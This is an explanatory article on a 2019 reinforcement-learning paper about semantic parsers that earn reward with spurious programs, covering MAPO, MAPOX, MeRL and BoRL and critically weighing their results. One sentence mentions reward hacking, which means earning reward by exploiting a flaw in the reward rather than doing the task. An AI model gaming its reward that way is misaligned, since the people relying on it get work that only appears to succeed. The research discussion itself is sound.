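# Learning from sparse and underspecified rewards: the 2019 paper by Agarwal, Liang, Schuurmans and Norouzi

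## What is a sparse and underspecified reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits tasks where checking a result is easier than writing down how to reach it. However, the training procedure judges attempts only by their reward, and an attempt can earn a high reward by luck.

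*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) studied a basic form of this problem, in which the only feedback is success or failure and a lucky success receives the same reward as a proper one. Rishabh Agarwal, Chen Liang, Dale Schuurmans and Mohammad Norouzi worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and Schuurmans also held a post at the University of Alberta. Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) described the work in a Google blog post of the same title in February. A short version appeared at a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2019) in New Orleans on 6 May, and the full paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Long Beach that June.

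A context, x, is one problem given to the model, such as a question with its table or an instruction with its maze. A trajectory, a, is the model's whole response, which may be a sequence of moves or a program written one token (one symbol or word) at a time. The policy is the model itself, viewed as a function that gives each possible trajectory a probability, π(a | x), in that context. The reward, R(a), is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it arrives only at the end. To compute it, the scoring rule uses information that the policy does not get, such as the right answer or the position of the goal.

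The training objective is the expected reward, which is the sum of π(a | x) × R(a) over all trajectories. With a reward of 0 or 1, that sum is the probability that the policy succeeds. The goal, however, is to succeed on held-out contexts, not just the training ones. On held-out contexts, the policy must produce a single trajectory, roughly the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

### Three programs, one answer

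The paper's main example is a medal table and a question: which nation won the most silver medals?

| Nation | Rank | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| GBR | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| CHN | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| RUS | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| GER | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| JPN | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| FRA | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The policy has to write a small program that extracts the answer. The silver program finds the row with the highest number under Silver and returns the nation. The gold program does the same with the Gold column, and the rank program finds the row with the lowest rank number. All three return the right answer, "USA", so each earns a reward of 1. Only the silver program matches the question's meaning. The other two are spurious trajectories, meaning they earn the reward by coincidence.

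This coincidence is common because the nation at the top of a medal table often leads in several columns. The ICML poster by Agarwal and colleagues uses a different table, where Nigeria comes first in gold, silver and rank.

Now put the same question to a made-up table, which ranks nations by their total of gold and silver medals:

| Nation | Rank | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 7 | 6 |
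| Norway | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 9 | 2 |

The silver program returns Canada, which is correct. The gold program returns Norway and the rank program returns Italy.

The policy writes a new program for each context, so it need not reuse the gold program on the new table, but it uses the same parameters for every context. Rewarding the gold program on the first table strengthens a link between the word "silver" and the Gold column, and that link remains when the policy writes programs for other tables. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar case from a task about moving figures around a scene. A man in a yellow hat happens to be wearing a red shirt. A program that picks him out by the shirt gets the right result, and rewarding it teaches the model that "man in the yellow hat" means a red shirt.

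Pasupat and Liang (2016) checked programs against additional tables in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*. They resampled the cells of Wikipedia tables to create altered versions, chose five of these per question, and paid crowd workers to answer the question again on each. They then discarded programs whose outputs didn't match the workers' answers. Where the procedure worked, it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs, but it eliminated every candidate for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for 9%. It also needs new human answers for every question, which Agarwal and colleagues wanted to avoid.

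### Three routes, one goal

The paper's other example is a maze. The agent (the usual word for a policy that acts) is blind. It receives the instruction "Right Up Up Right", makes its moves, and earns 1 if it reaches the goal. Write each position as (squares to the right, squares up), starting from (0, 0), with the goal at (2, 2). Three of the routes that succeed are these:

| Route | Moves | Positions |
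|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Right, Up, Up, Right | (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) |
| Detour | Left, Right, Right, Up, Up, Right | (−1,0), (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) |
| Swapped | Up, Right, Right, Up | (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) |

The swapped route is the one an agent would take if it confused "Right" with "Up". It still reaches the goal here because the instruction contains two of each. Given "Right Right Up", the same agent would end at (1, 2) when the goal is at (2, 1). The detour is a milder fault, since it follows the instructed route after a wasted step left and back. But the mazes in the experiments have deadly traps and a step limit, so an agent that habitually steps left first will sometimes fail. Agarwal and Norouzi point out that a blind agent can handle new instructions only by interpreting them correctly.

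(The experiments add a twist. The agent receives each instruction backwards, so that "Left Up Right" stands for the moves Right, Up, Left. "Right Up Up Right" reads the same in both directions, so the example holds either way.)

### Hard to find and hard to tell apart

The maze has 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of four moves. On an open grid, six of them end at (2, 2), and one of those six follows the instruction. The reward is sparse because the other 250 sequences get no reward, which makes successes hard to find. It is also underspecified because five of the six successes are accidental, which makes the right one hard to recognise. Both problems get worse with distance. If the goal is six squares right and six up, there are about 16.8 million sequences of twelve moves, of which 924, or about one in 18,000, reach the goal and still only one follows the instruction.

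The problem is even worse for programs. One of the domains that Guu and colleagues used has more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs. Across their experiments, an average example had at least 1,600 programs that reached the right result, nearly all of them spurious. For WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables, Pasupat and Liang found about 25,000 programs per question that return the right answer. About 3,000 of these were correct on average, because an expressive language offers many ways to write the same computation. The number of correct programs varies enormously between questions, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but by these figures most programs that return the right answer do so by accident.

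More searching helps with sparsity but not with underspecification. It may even make underspecification worse, since a wider search finds more spurious programs along with the correct ones. The two problems also compound each other, as Guu and colleagues describe. A policy mostly explores programs to which it already assigns high probability, and short spurious programs tend to turn up first. Training makes these more probable, so the policy becomes less and less likely to find the correct program.

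An underspecified reward gives the same score to intended and accidental success in the context at hand, though the same scoring rule may separate them in another context. A misspecified reward scores some unintended behaviour at least as high as the intended behaviour in every context. The medal reward is underspecified rather than misspecified, because it gives the gold program 0 on the made-up table. A rule that gave 1 for naming whichever nation has rank 1 would be misspecified, because the rank program would get that reward on every table. Agarwal and colleagues warn that underspecified rewards may lead to reward hacking, which means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

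A reward is less underspecified when a program must meet more conditions to earn it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the problem is less serious when one program must fit several input-output pairs. It is more serious for a question about a table, where the program only has to produce one answer from one table.

### Why train on answers alone?

The obvious remedy for spurious programs is to show the model correct ones. Semantic parsing, the task of turning questions into programs, began that way. Weakly supervised semantic parsing learns from question-answer pairs instead of example programs.

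Datasets usually provide answers instead of programs because answers are cheaper to collect. Only people who know the formal language can write the programs, as *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) explains, while an annotator who supplies an answer needs to know only the answer. Pasupat and Liang built WikiTableQuestions this way in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015). Crowd workers wrote questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables and other workers answered them, without anyone writing a program. Pasupat and Liang kept the 22,033 questions for which at least two workers agreed on the answer. The test tables do not appear in the training set, so a policy that relied on coincidences in the training tables cannot rely on them at test time.

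The cost argument is weaker than it sounds. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, gave an expert 50 questions about Freebase, a large public database of facts. With a purpose-built interface, the expert needed 21 seconds to write each program, against 82 seconds to look up each answer by hand. The test involved only one expert, and many of the questions were simple. But Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*, later had two annotators who knew the database language SQL work through the WikiTableQuestions training set itself. They wrote queries for 11,468 questions, 81.1% of the total, at an average of 33.9 seconds each. That comes to about 108 hours, not counting any checking, which is a manageable amount of work for a dataset that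 a whole research field uses. However, it requires people who can write SQL, and almost a fifth of the questions were left without a query.

So the lack of example programs for table questions was partly a choice. For WikiSQL, the other table benchmark in the 2019 paper, it was entirely a choice, because the dataset includes a program for every question and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the programs. Table questions are best seen as a convenient place to study a more general situation, in which someone can check an outcome but has no worked example of how to reach it.

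### What MAPO already did

Agarwal and colleagues built on Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), a method that Liang, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*. Chen Liang and Norouzi co-wrote both papers.

MAPO mainly addresses sparsity. The standard way to train a policy is to sample trajectories from it, score them, and use them to estimate a gradient, the direction to change the parameters to raise expected reward. When successes are rare, most batches contain none, and the estimate varies widely from one batch to the next. The policy can also find a successful trajectory and later lose it.

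MAPO therefore keeps a memory buffer, a store of the successful trajectories found so far for each context. Write π_B for the total probability that the current policy gives to the trajectories in the buffer. The expected reward then splits into two parts:

expected reward = π_B × (average reward inside the buffer) + (1 − π_B) × (average reward outside the buffer)

Each average weights trajectories by the policy's own probabilities. If the buffer is small, MAPO can go through every trajectory in it and compute the inside part of the gradient exactly. For the outside part, it draws fresh samples from the policy and discards any that are already in the buffer. Adding the two parts with their weights gives an estimate that is unbiased (correct on average) and has low variance, because only the outside part is sampled. If the buffer's trajectories have a total probability of 1%, a batch of 100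 ordinary samples would miss all of them more than a third of the time, whereas MAPO includes them at every step.

Two additions make this practical. Early in training π_B is tiny, so MAPO replaces it with a fixed minimum (0.1 in Agarwal and colleagues' maze experiments), which introduces some bias until π_B exceeds that minimum. And because a program always gives the same result on the same table, MAPO records the programs it has explored and doesn't explore them again.

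None of this distinguishes a correct program from a spurious one. Liang and colleagues recognised the problem, giving the example of a program that answers "what is two times two" by computing 2 + 2. They objected to earlier buffer methods partly because those methods gave equal weight to every stored successful program, including spurious ones. MAPO instead weights each stored program by its current probability, which is faithful to the expected reward but favours programs that are already more probable. Guu and colleagues had shown that, in expected-reward training generally, a spurious program 100 times as probable as the correct one gets about 99% of the gradient weight.

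A subtly wrong program can earn full reward by accident. One question in WikiTableQuestions asks how many languages have at least 20,000 speakers. A policy trained with MAPO wrote a program that counts the languages with more than 20,000. The program returned the right answer and earned full reward because no language in that table had exactly 20,000 speakers.

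## How does the method find successes and decide which to trust?

A policy can learn the silver program rather than the gold one only if the silver program is in the memory buffer and training favours it over the accidental successes stored beside it. Agarwal and colleagues handle these requirements in separate stages. An exploration stage collects as many different successes as possible, including spurious ones. A reward-learning stage then determines which of them should get more weight.

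### Two objectives that disagree

The exploration stage rests on a comparison between two training objectives. One is the expected reward, or probability of success, which MAPO uses. The other is iterative maximum likelihood (IML), the average log-probability of the successful trajectories. For one context with n of them:

IML = (1/n) × sum of log π(a) over successful trajectories

Nobody knows the full set of successes in advance, so IML trains the policy on those found so far and keeps sampling from it to find more.

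Suppose that only the silver, gold and rank programs answer the medal question correctly, and compare two possible policies:

| | Silver | Gold | Rank | All failures | Expected reward | IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.20 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −3.08 |

Policy B has the higher expected reward because it never fails. However, it nearly always writes the gold program and gives two other successes almost no probability. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so policy A has the higher IML score.

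The gradients differ in the same way. The expected-reward gradient gives more weight to programs that are already probable, while the IML gradient weights all successes equally. Under policy B, the expected-reward gradient gives the gold program 98 times the weight of the silver program.

### Two directions of one divergence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the contrast with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

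KL(p ‖ q) = sum of p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )

Swapping p and q gives a different number, because the first distribution decides how much each trajectory counts.

Let π* be an ideal policy that gives each of the n successes probability 1/n and gives failures none. ("Ideal" refers only to the original reward, since π* includes the spurious successes.) A line of algebra gives:

KL(π* ‖ π) = −log n − IML

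Maximizing IML therefore minimizes this divergence. Every success counts equally in the sum, so giving any of them low probability increases the divergence. This direction of the divergence is called mode covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

The other direction needs a softer ideal policy, π*_τ, which gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R(a)/τ). The number τ is a temperature. At high temperatures successes are only slightly more probable than failures, and as τ approaches zero π*_τ approaches π*. With Z as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

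KL(π ‖ π*_τ) = log Z − (expected reward + τ × entropy of π) / τ

Maximizing expected reward with an entropy bonus, which favors policies that spread their probability widely, minimizes this divergence in the mode-seeking direction. The policy's probabilities weight the sum, so a success that the policy ignores adds almost nothing to the divergence, while probability on failures adds a lot. In their blog post, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The mode-covering fit stretches across both peaks, and the mode-seeking fit settles on one.

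A policy flexible enough to match π*_τ exactly would have the same optimum in either direction of the KL divergence. When the reward is only 0 or 1 and there is no entropy bonus, expected reward has no built-in preference for a single success. It is 1 for every policy that always succeeds, whether the policy writes one program or a thousand, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In this setting, KL(π ‖ π*) is infinite for any policy that gives failures some probability, as standard neural policies do.

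Policies concentrate their probability on a few programs for other reasons. One is that the gradient favors programs that are already probable. Another is that a real policy usually cannot match the ideal, and when it cannot, a small gain in success rate can outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman compares a policy that succeeds 93% of the time, with nearly the ideal mix of answers, to one that succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. At a low enough temperature, the second policy scores higher.

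### MAPOX: collect widely, then train narrowly

IML's even spread helps exploration. Agarwal and colleagues trained policies with IML and with MAPO on both table datasets and counted how many different successful programs each run found per question. IML generally found many more, especially on WikiSQL, and it reduced the share of questions with no successful program by a few percentage points.

The same spread is a drawback for the final policy, because IML pushes the policy to give every spurious program in the buffer as much probability as the correct one. Training on expected reward lets the policy drop some successful programs, so it can come to favor one that fits the patterns in other questions.

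MAPOX (short for "MAPO eXploratory") therefore uses the objectives in turn. It puts all the successful programs found while training with IML and MAPO into the memory buffer, then starts MAPO from there. One IML run per dataset supplied the extra programs, except in the experiments that combined ten models, which needed one IML run for each of ten training splits. The buffer is more likely to contain the correct program, but it also contains more spurious ones, and MAPOX adds no new way to tell them apart.

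This account also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed. Abolafia and colleagues reported in 2018 that IML beat expected reward at writing programs, while a 2017 paper led by Chen Liang found the reverse for answering questions about a database. In the 2018 tasks, each program had to fit several input-output pairs, so the main difficulty was finding any success at all, which is where IML does well.

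Guu and colleagues concluded from the same gradient weights that training itself should weight successes more equally, so that a correct program with a low probability could catch up. Agarwal and colleagues use equal weighting only in the search. Which choice is better depends on whether the correct program is held back more by its low initial probability or by the number of spurious programs.

### Where the idea came from

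Norouzi and Schuurmans had worked on these objectives for several years. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that regularized expected reward and a form of maximum likelihood both minimize the KL divergence between the model and the same exponentiated-reward distribution, but in opposite directions. Its method trains a model on outputs sampled from that distribution. Sampling was easy in speech recognition and translation because the correct output was known and could be altered slightly to make near-copies, with closer copies more likely. IML is the special case in which the reward is 0 or 1 and the temperature approaches zero.

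Sampling from the ideal distribution is much harder when there is no correct output to copy. In *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016), Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans approximated it by sampling from the current policy and weighting each sample in proportion to exp(R(a)/τ) / π(a). The largest weights therefore go to high-reward trajectories that the policy considers unlikely. They added this mode-covering term to the ordinary expected reward and tested the sum on six small algorithmic tasks. On multi-digit addition, 18 of 60 training runs succeeded, compared with at most one of 60 for expected reward with an entropy bonus. On the easier task of copying a sequence, 45 runs succeeded, compared with as many as 54 for the entropy bonus.

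Nachum and colleagues optimized both terms together, whereas MAPOX optimizes one after the other. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to starting at an infinite temperature and then switching to zero.

The same choice between mode-seeking and mode-covering divergences has come up again in training language models with verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check such as an answer key. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a mode-seeking penalty left a model with a single style of solution, while a mode-covering one produced several. The penalty there measures distance from an earlier version of the model, not from an ideal policy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses a family of divergences that runs continuously from mode-covering, which gives more variety, to mode-seeking, which gives more precision. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in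 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself and divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of outcomes that are already common.

### A second reward that ranks the successes

Once the buffer is full, the silver and gold programs still both earn 1. The auxiliary reward is meant to break the tie:

R_φ(a, x) = (φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂ + …) × R(a)

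Each f is a feature, a number that describes the whole trajectory and how it relates to its context, and each φ is a learned weight. Multiplying by the original reward makes the auxiliary reward zero for every failure, so it can only rank successes against each other.

MeRL uses eleven features for table questions. Several measure how many of the names, numbers and dates shared by the question and the table also appear in the program. Others measure how well the program's columns match the wording of the question, and one reflects the number of expressions in the program. On the medal question, the silver program scores better than the gold program on the column features because "silver" appears in the question. MeRL's learned weights favour shorter programs with more matches.

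For the maze, the features compare word counts in the instruction with move counts in the route. One checks whether "Right" appears in the instruction as many times as the route moves right. There are 16 such comparisons for single words and moves, and 256 more for pairs. MeRL has only 18 numbers to learn, because the pair weights are computed from the 16 single weights and two extra numbers. Single counts are enough to detect the detour from the earlier example, which moves right three times when the instruction says "Right" twice. Pair counts are needed to detect the swapped route, which matches the instruction with two moves in each direction but lacks the instruction's "Up Up".

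A policy could in principle learn such preferences by itself, but Agarwal and colleagues expected its preferences to be needlessly complex because it generates one token at a time and has limited access to features of the whole trajectory. They accurately describe their approach as learning rewards without demonstrations, but a person still has to choose the features, and that choice limits which programs the method can tell apart. The table features can't separate "at least 20,000 speakers" from "more than 20,000 speakers", because both programs use the same number, the same column and the same number of expressions.

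### How MeRL learns the weights

No one labels the spurious programs, so the auxiliary reward's weights need some other training signal. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that a policy trained on spurious successes will do worse on new contexts. If so, the policy's performance on a validation set it does not train on indicates how good the auxiliary reward is.

MeRL adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, and the reward weights, φ, together. The paper prints both updates with minus signs even though it maximizes both objectives. Written as ascent, with step sizes α and β, one pass of the loop goes like this:

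1. Take a batch of training contexts and a batch of validation contexts. Sample trajectories from the policy and add any successes to a training buffer and a validation buffer.
2. Take a policy step on the auxiliary reward: θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of O_train with respect to θ).
3. Compute the validation score of the new policy, O_val(θ′).
4. Adjust the weights to raise that score: φ′ = φ + β × (gradient of O_val(θ′) with respect to φ).
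5. Keep θ′ and φ′, and repeat.

O_train is the sum of R_φ(a, x) × π(a | x) over the training buffer, plus an entropy bonus. O_val is the sum of R(a) × π(a | x) over the validation buffer, where R is the original reward.

The fourth step is the unusual one, since φ does not appear in the formula for O_val. It affects the validation score only through the policy step, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

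change in O_val per change in φ = (change in O_val per change in θ′) × (change in θ′ per change in φ)

Differentiating through a training step came from earlier work on meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. Zheng and colleagues had used a learned extra reward in 2018, but they tuned it to raise the original reward, whereas MeRL tunes its extra reward for success on held-out contexts.

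The validation score is the probability the policy gives to stored successes, which changes smoothly as the policy changes. Accuracy would not work as the score because it changes only when a different program becomes the policy's top choice, so it provides no usable gradient. Some of the stored validation successes are spurious, since they come from searches with policies trained on the original reward. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these do limited harm because the auxiliary reward affects the validation score only indirectly. It never scores a validation trajectory, and can raise the validation score only by changing what the policy learns from the training contexts. A coincidence in one validation table will seldom help in the training contexts.

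### A worked example

In a simple example, a policy has one parameter, θ. It follows the instruction (F) with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise takes a shortcut (S). Both succeed in training, but only F succeeds in validation. F and S have weights w_F and w_S, which both start at 1. θ starts at 0, so p = 0.5, with both step sizes set to 1 and entropy left out.

The training objective is w_F × p + w_S × (1 − p). Its gradient with respect to θ is (w_F − w_S) × p × (1 − p), which equals 0.25 × (w_F − w_S) at p = 0.5. The original reward would leave the policy at 0.5 because it rewards F and S equally, which makes the gradient zero.

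The first policy step therefore changes nothing, and θ′ = 0. But the step would have changed θ if the weights had been different. Raising w_F by a small amount would have raised θ′ by 0.25 times that amount, and raising w_S would have lowered it by as much. The validation score is just p, which rises by 0.25 per unit of θ′. Multiplying the factors gives:

- gradient for w_F: 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.0625
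- gradient for w_S: 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625

The new weights are 1.0625 and 0.9375. They differ by 0.125, so the next policy step raises θ by 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.03125, which raises the probability of F to about 0.508. The weights then move further apart, so the following policy step is about twice as large.

This works only because the shortcut, S, fails in the validation context. If S succeeded there too, the validation score would be 1 whatever the policy did, and the weights would never change. The example also gives F and S their own weights, whereas MeRL assigns weights to features that recur across contexts, so evidence from one table can affect the ranking of programs on another.

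### BoRL: the same goal without the gradient

Agarwal and colleagues did not know whether this would work, so they also built an alternative, Bayesian Optimization Reward-Learning (BoRL), which treats the whole training process as a black box. BoRL picks a set of weights, keeps only the top-ranked successes in the buffer, trains a policy for a fixed number of steps and measures its validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose which weights to try next.

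BoRL can optimize any validation measure, including accuracy, because it needs no gradient. It also searches the whole range of weights, while MeRL follows the gradient from its starting point and may stop at a local optimum. BoRL evaluates weights using a fully trained policy, while MeRL evaluates them after a single policy update.

BoRL requires a lot of computation, with 384 training runs for WikiSQL, 512 for WikiTableQuestions and 2,064 for the maze. It also keeps the reward fixed within each run, while MeRL can change the reward as the policy improves. With so many runs, some will score well on the validation set by luck. For the table tasks, Agarwal and colleagues therefore retrained the best few settings five times each and chose between them by average validation accuracy. MeRL outperformed BoRL on all three tasks.

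*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) introduced GERS, a method with the same outer loop. GERS uses evolutionary search to tune a learned addition to the reward, guided only by scores from validation environments. It was tested on four simulated control tasks with altered physics, such as a heavier body or a more slippery floor. Its average test score was higher than that of ordinary training on all four, including 1,674 against 622 for a hopping robot, but with five trials per task, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Usaratniwart and colleagues also note that some of the gain may come from picking the best of many trained policies rather than from the reward. Their paper does not cite the 2019 work, so the similarity is not evidence that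 GERS was derived from it.

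## What did the experiments show?

MeRL is based on the idea that training on accidental successes makes a policy perform worse in new contexts. Agarwal and colleagues first tested this in the maze, where they could choose which accidental successes the policy trained on. They then tested it on the two table benchmarks, where they didn't have that control.

### The maze: the same training score, very different policies

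Each maze was a 7-by-7 grid with 14 traps in random positions and a goal in one corner. Agarwal and colleagues generated 300 mazes, used 240 for training and 60 for validation, and tested the agents on 300 new ones. To take exploration out of the experiment, they gave every agent a fixed buffer that already held the instructed route for each training maze. One agent trained on those routes alone. The other three also had a fixed number of spurious routes in their buffers.

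| Routes in the buffer | Reward | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed and spurious | Original | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Instructed and spurious | Original plus BoRL | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| Instructed and spurious | Original plus MeRL | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Instructed only | Original | 95.7% | 92.6% |

The figures are averages over five runs. All four agents solved nearly 100% of their training mazes, so nothing in the training score distinguished the agent that would solve 93% of new mazes from the one that would solve 70%. The agents had the same neural architecture, and all of them had the right route available. This makes the 22.8-point difference on the test mazes the paper's cleanest evidence that spurious successes harm generalization. (The exact size of the loss matters less, since it presumably depends on how many spurious routes the buffer contains.)

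MeRL closed 4.7 points of the 22.8-point gap between the two kinds of reward, or about 21%. Agarwal and colleagues write that it bridges the gap, which is a generous description because about four fifths of the gap remained. MeRL did much better on the validation mazes, where it closed 10.0 of 22.7 points, or 44%.

MeRL probably fitted its reward partly to the 60 validation mazes. It scored 8.5 points higher on validation than on test, whereas the other three agents scored about 3 points higher. BoRL used the same validation mazes and still recovered about the same share of the gap on both sets (10% on validation and 11% on test). Unlike BoRL, MeRL keeps adjusting its reward during training, which gives it many more chances to pick up the peculiarities of those mazes. The extra 5 points or so amount to only about three of the 60 mazes, so this explanation is reasonable but not firmly established.

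MeRL's policy also began as a copy of the agent trained on the original reward, then trained for another 5,000 passes through the data. The other agents trained for 8,000 passes in total. The extra training probably explains little of the gain, because the original agent had already solved nearly all its training mazes, but the paper has no control for it.

### Table questions: two sources of improvement

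The table benchmarks are a harder test because the policy has to find its own successes, and nobody has guaranteed that the correct program is among them. These are the test accuracies, again averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9% (±0.5) | 72.4% (±0.3) |
| MAPOX | 43.3% (±0.4) | 74.2% (±0.4) |
| BoRL | 43.8% (±0.2) | 74.2% (±0.2) |
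| MeRL | 44.1% (±0.2) | 74.8% (±0.2) |

MAPOX adds wider exploration to MAPO, and MeRL adds a learned reward to MAPOX, so MeRL's gain over MAPO can be divided between the two changes. On WikiTableQuestions, wider exploration added 0.4 points and the learned reward added 0.8. On WikiSQL, wider exploration added 1.8 points and the learned reward added 0.6.

The difference is probably due in part to how thoroughly MAPO had already searched each dataset. Liang and colleagues filled its starting buffer by trying 50,000 random programs per question on WikiTableQuestions, but only 1,000 on WikiSQL, because they lacked the computing power for more. That left more programs for MAPOX to find on WikiSQL. WikiSQL questions also need fewer kinds of operation, which may allow fewer spurious programs and leave less for a second reward to correct.

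The exploration figures are not fully reliable, because MAPO and MAPOX differed in more than the buffer. On WikiTableQuestions, MAPOX started from an already trained MAPO policy, and its 0.4-point lead over five runs could be due to chance. On WikiSQL, MAPOX used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, while MAPO kept its original settings without such regularization. Some of the 1.8-point gain may come from better training settings.

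The reward-learning figures are more reliable. MAPOX and MeRL had the same kind of starting point and the same dropout on each benchmark, and MeRL's lead over MAPOX is three to four times its standard error on both. That lead was slightly larger on test questions than on validation questions, so there is no sign of the overfitting seen in the maze. This may be because these benchmarks have far more than 60 validation contexts.

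Researchers often report results for an ensemble too, which combines the outputs of several separately trained models. On WikiTableQuestions, an ensemble of ten MeRL models scored 46.9% and one of ten MAPO models scored 46.3%, so MeRL's advantage was half what it was with single models. On WikiSQL, ensembles of five models scored 76.9% with MeRL and 74.2% with MAPO.

That last MAPO figure differs from the 74.9% in the abstract of MAPO's own paper because Liang and colleagues obtained 74.9% with ten models, not five. MeRL's five models still beat MAPO's ten by 2 points. Liang and colleagues reported single-model averages of 43.1% and 72.1%, close to the 42.9% and 72.4% in the 2019 comparison, so the later paper did not compare MeRL against a weakened version of MAPO.

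All these systems learned from answers alone. A single MeRL model came within 4 points of the best WikiSQL parser that Liang and colleagues listed in 2018, which had trained on the dataset's example programs and scored 78.5%.

### Why not fix the policy afterwards?

If eleven features can help tell good programs from bad ones, a simpler way to use them would be to train the policy on the original reward and then use the features to choose among its candidate programs at test time.

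On WikiTableQuestions, Agarwal and colleagues took policies trained with MAPOX and fitted a linear scoring function on the validation set to re-rank each policy's most probable programs. Re-ranking by the function's features alone lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding the policy's own probability to the score gave a net gain of 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for MeRL.

Re-ranking is harder than providing the auxiliary reward, which only has to rank successful programs. The correct answer is not available at test time, so the re-ranker must also separate right answers from wrong ones. A short program that mentions the right column can easily be wrong. The 3.0-point drop shows that the features are a poor guide to correctness by themselves, even though they are useful for choosing between successful programs.

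The comparison supports using the features during training, but it does not establish that the weights have to be learned. A person might have guessed MeRL's preference for short programs with many matches, and the paper has no baseline with weights set by hand. Agarwal and colleagues say only that the weights are hard to tune manually. The closest test is BoRL, which uses fixed weights. It gained 0.5 points over MAPOX on WikiTableQuestions and nothing on WikiSQL.

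In every experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Agarwal and colleagues left more powerful models, such as neural networks, to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks where nobody knows which features to measure.

### Right answers from wrong programs

The paper's appendix compares programs that MAPO and MeRL policies generated for the same questions. One question asks which tree is the most dense in India. The MAPO program finds the densest tree in the whole table, which happens to grow in India. The MeRL program selects the rows for India, then finds the densest tree among them. Another question asks who was the first "oldest living president". The MAPO program returns the president in the first row, which is correct only because the table is in date order, while the MeRL program finds the earliest date.

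The features plausibly helped in both cases, because the better program uses more of what the question mentions. In the appendix's remaining pair, on the question about languages with "at least 20,000 speakers", the MeRL policy produced the correct comparison, although the features do not distinguish its program from MAPO's wrong one. The policy must have learned the distinction from other questions or got it right by luck. Three chosen examples cannot show how often MeRL's programs are better.

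The accuracy figures also cannot distinguish a sound program from one that returns the right answer by accident, because they count any right answer as a success, as the training reward does. They do capture some of the harm from spurious training, since a policy that has learned a coincidence will often fail on new tables.

To measure the problem directly, people have to read the programs. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) did this in *HiTab* for a new set of questions about tables with several levels of headings. They trained parsers on answers alone with three objectives: MAPO, maximum marginal likelihood (MML) and REINFORCE. MML raises the total probability of the stored successes, however that total is divided among them, while REINFORCE learns from fresh samples of the policy. They then wrote correct programs by hand for 150 validation questions and checked how often a parser had reached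 the right answer with a wrong program.

They also trained each parser with extra human annotations that linked parts of the question to table cells and recorded the calculation involved.

| Objective | Accuracy, answers only | Spurious, answers only | Accuracy, with annotations | Spurious, with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 40.7% | 19.0% | 44.3% | 10.7% |
| MML | 36.7% | 22.7% | 45.1% | 10.3% |
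| REINFORCE | 38.4% | 39.3% | 39.7% | 23.9% |

Accuracy is measured on the test set. The spurious rate is almost certainly a percentage of the correctly answered questions, though Cheng and colleagues do not specify this. REINFORCE answered only 42.7% of the validation questions correctly, so if its 39.3% spurious rate were a percentage of all questions, nearly every right answer would have come from a wrong program. If the rate is a percentage of correct answers, MAPO's 19% means that about one in five of its right answers came from a wrong program. That is roughly a dozen programs in the sample, so the true rate could be well above or below 19%.

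Accuracy also ranks two of these methods in the wrong order. On the validation questions, REINFORCE scored 42.7% and MML 38.9%. After subtracting the estimated share of spurious successes, REINFORCE falls to about 26% and MML to about 30%. A method can therefore lead by a few points in accuracy even though it interprets fewer questions correctly, and MeRL leads MAPOX by less than one point.

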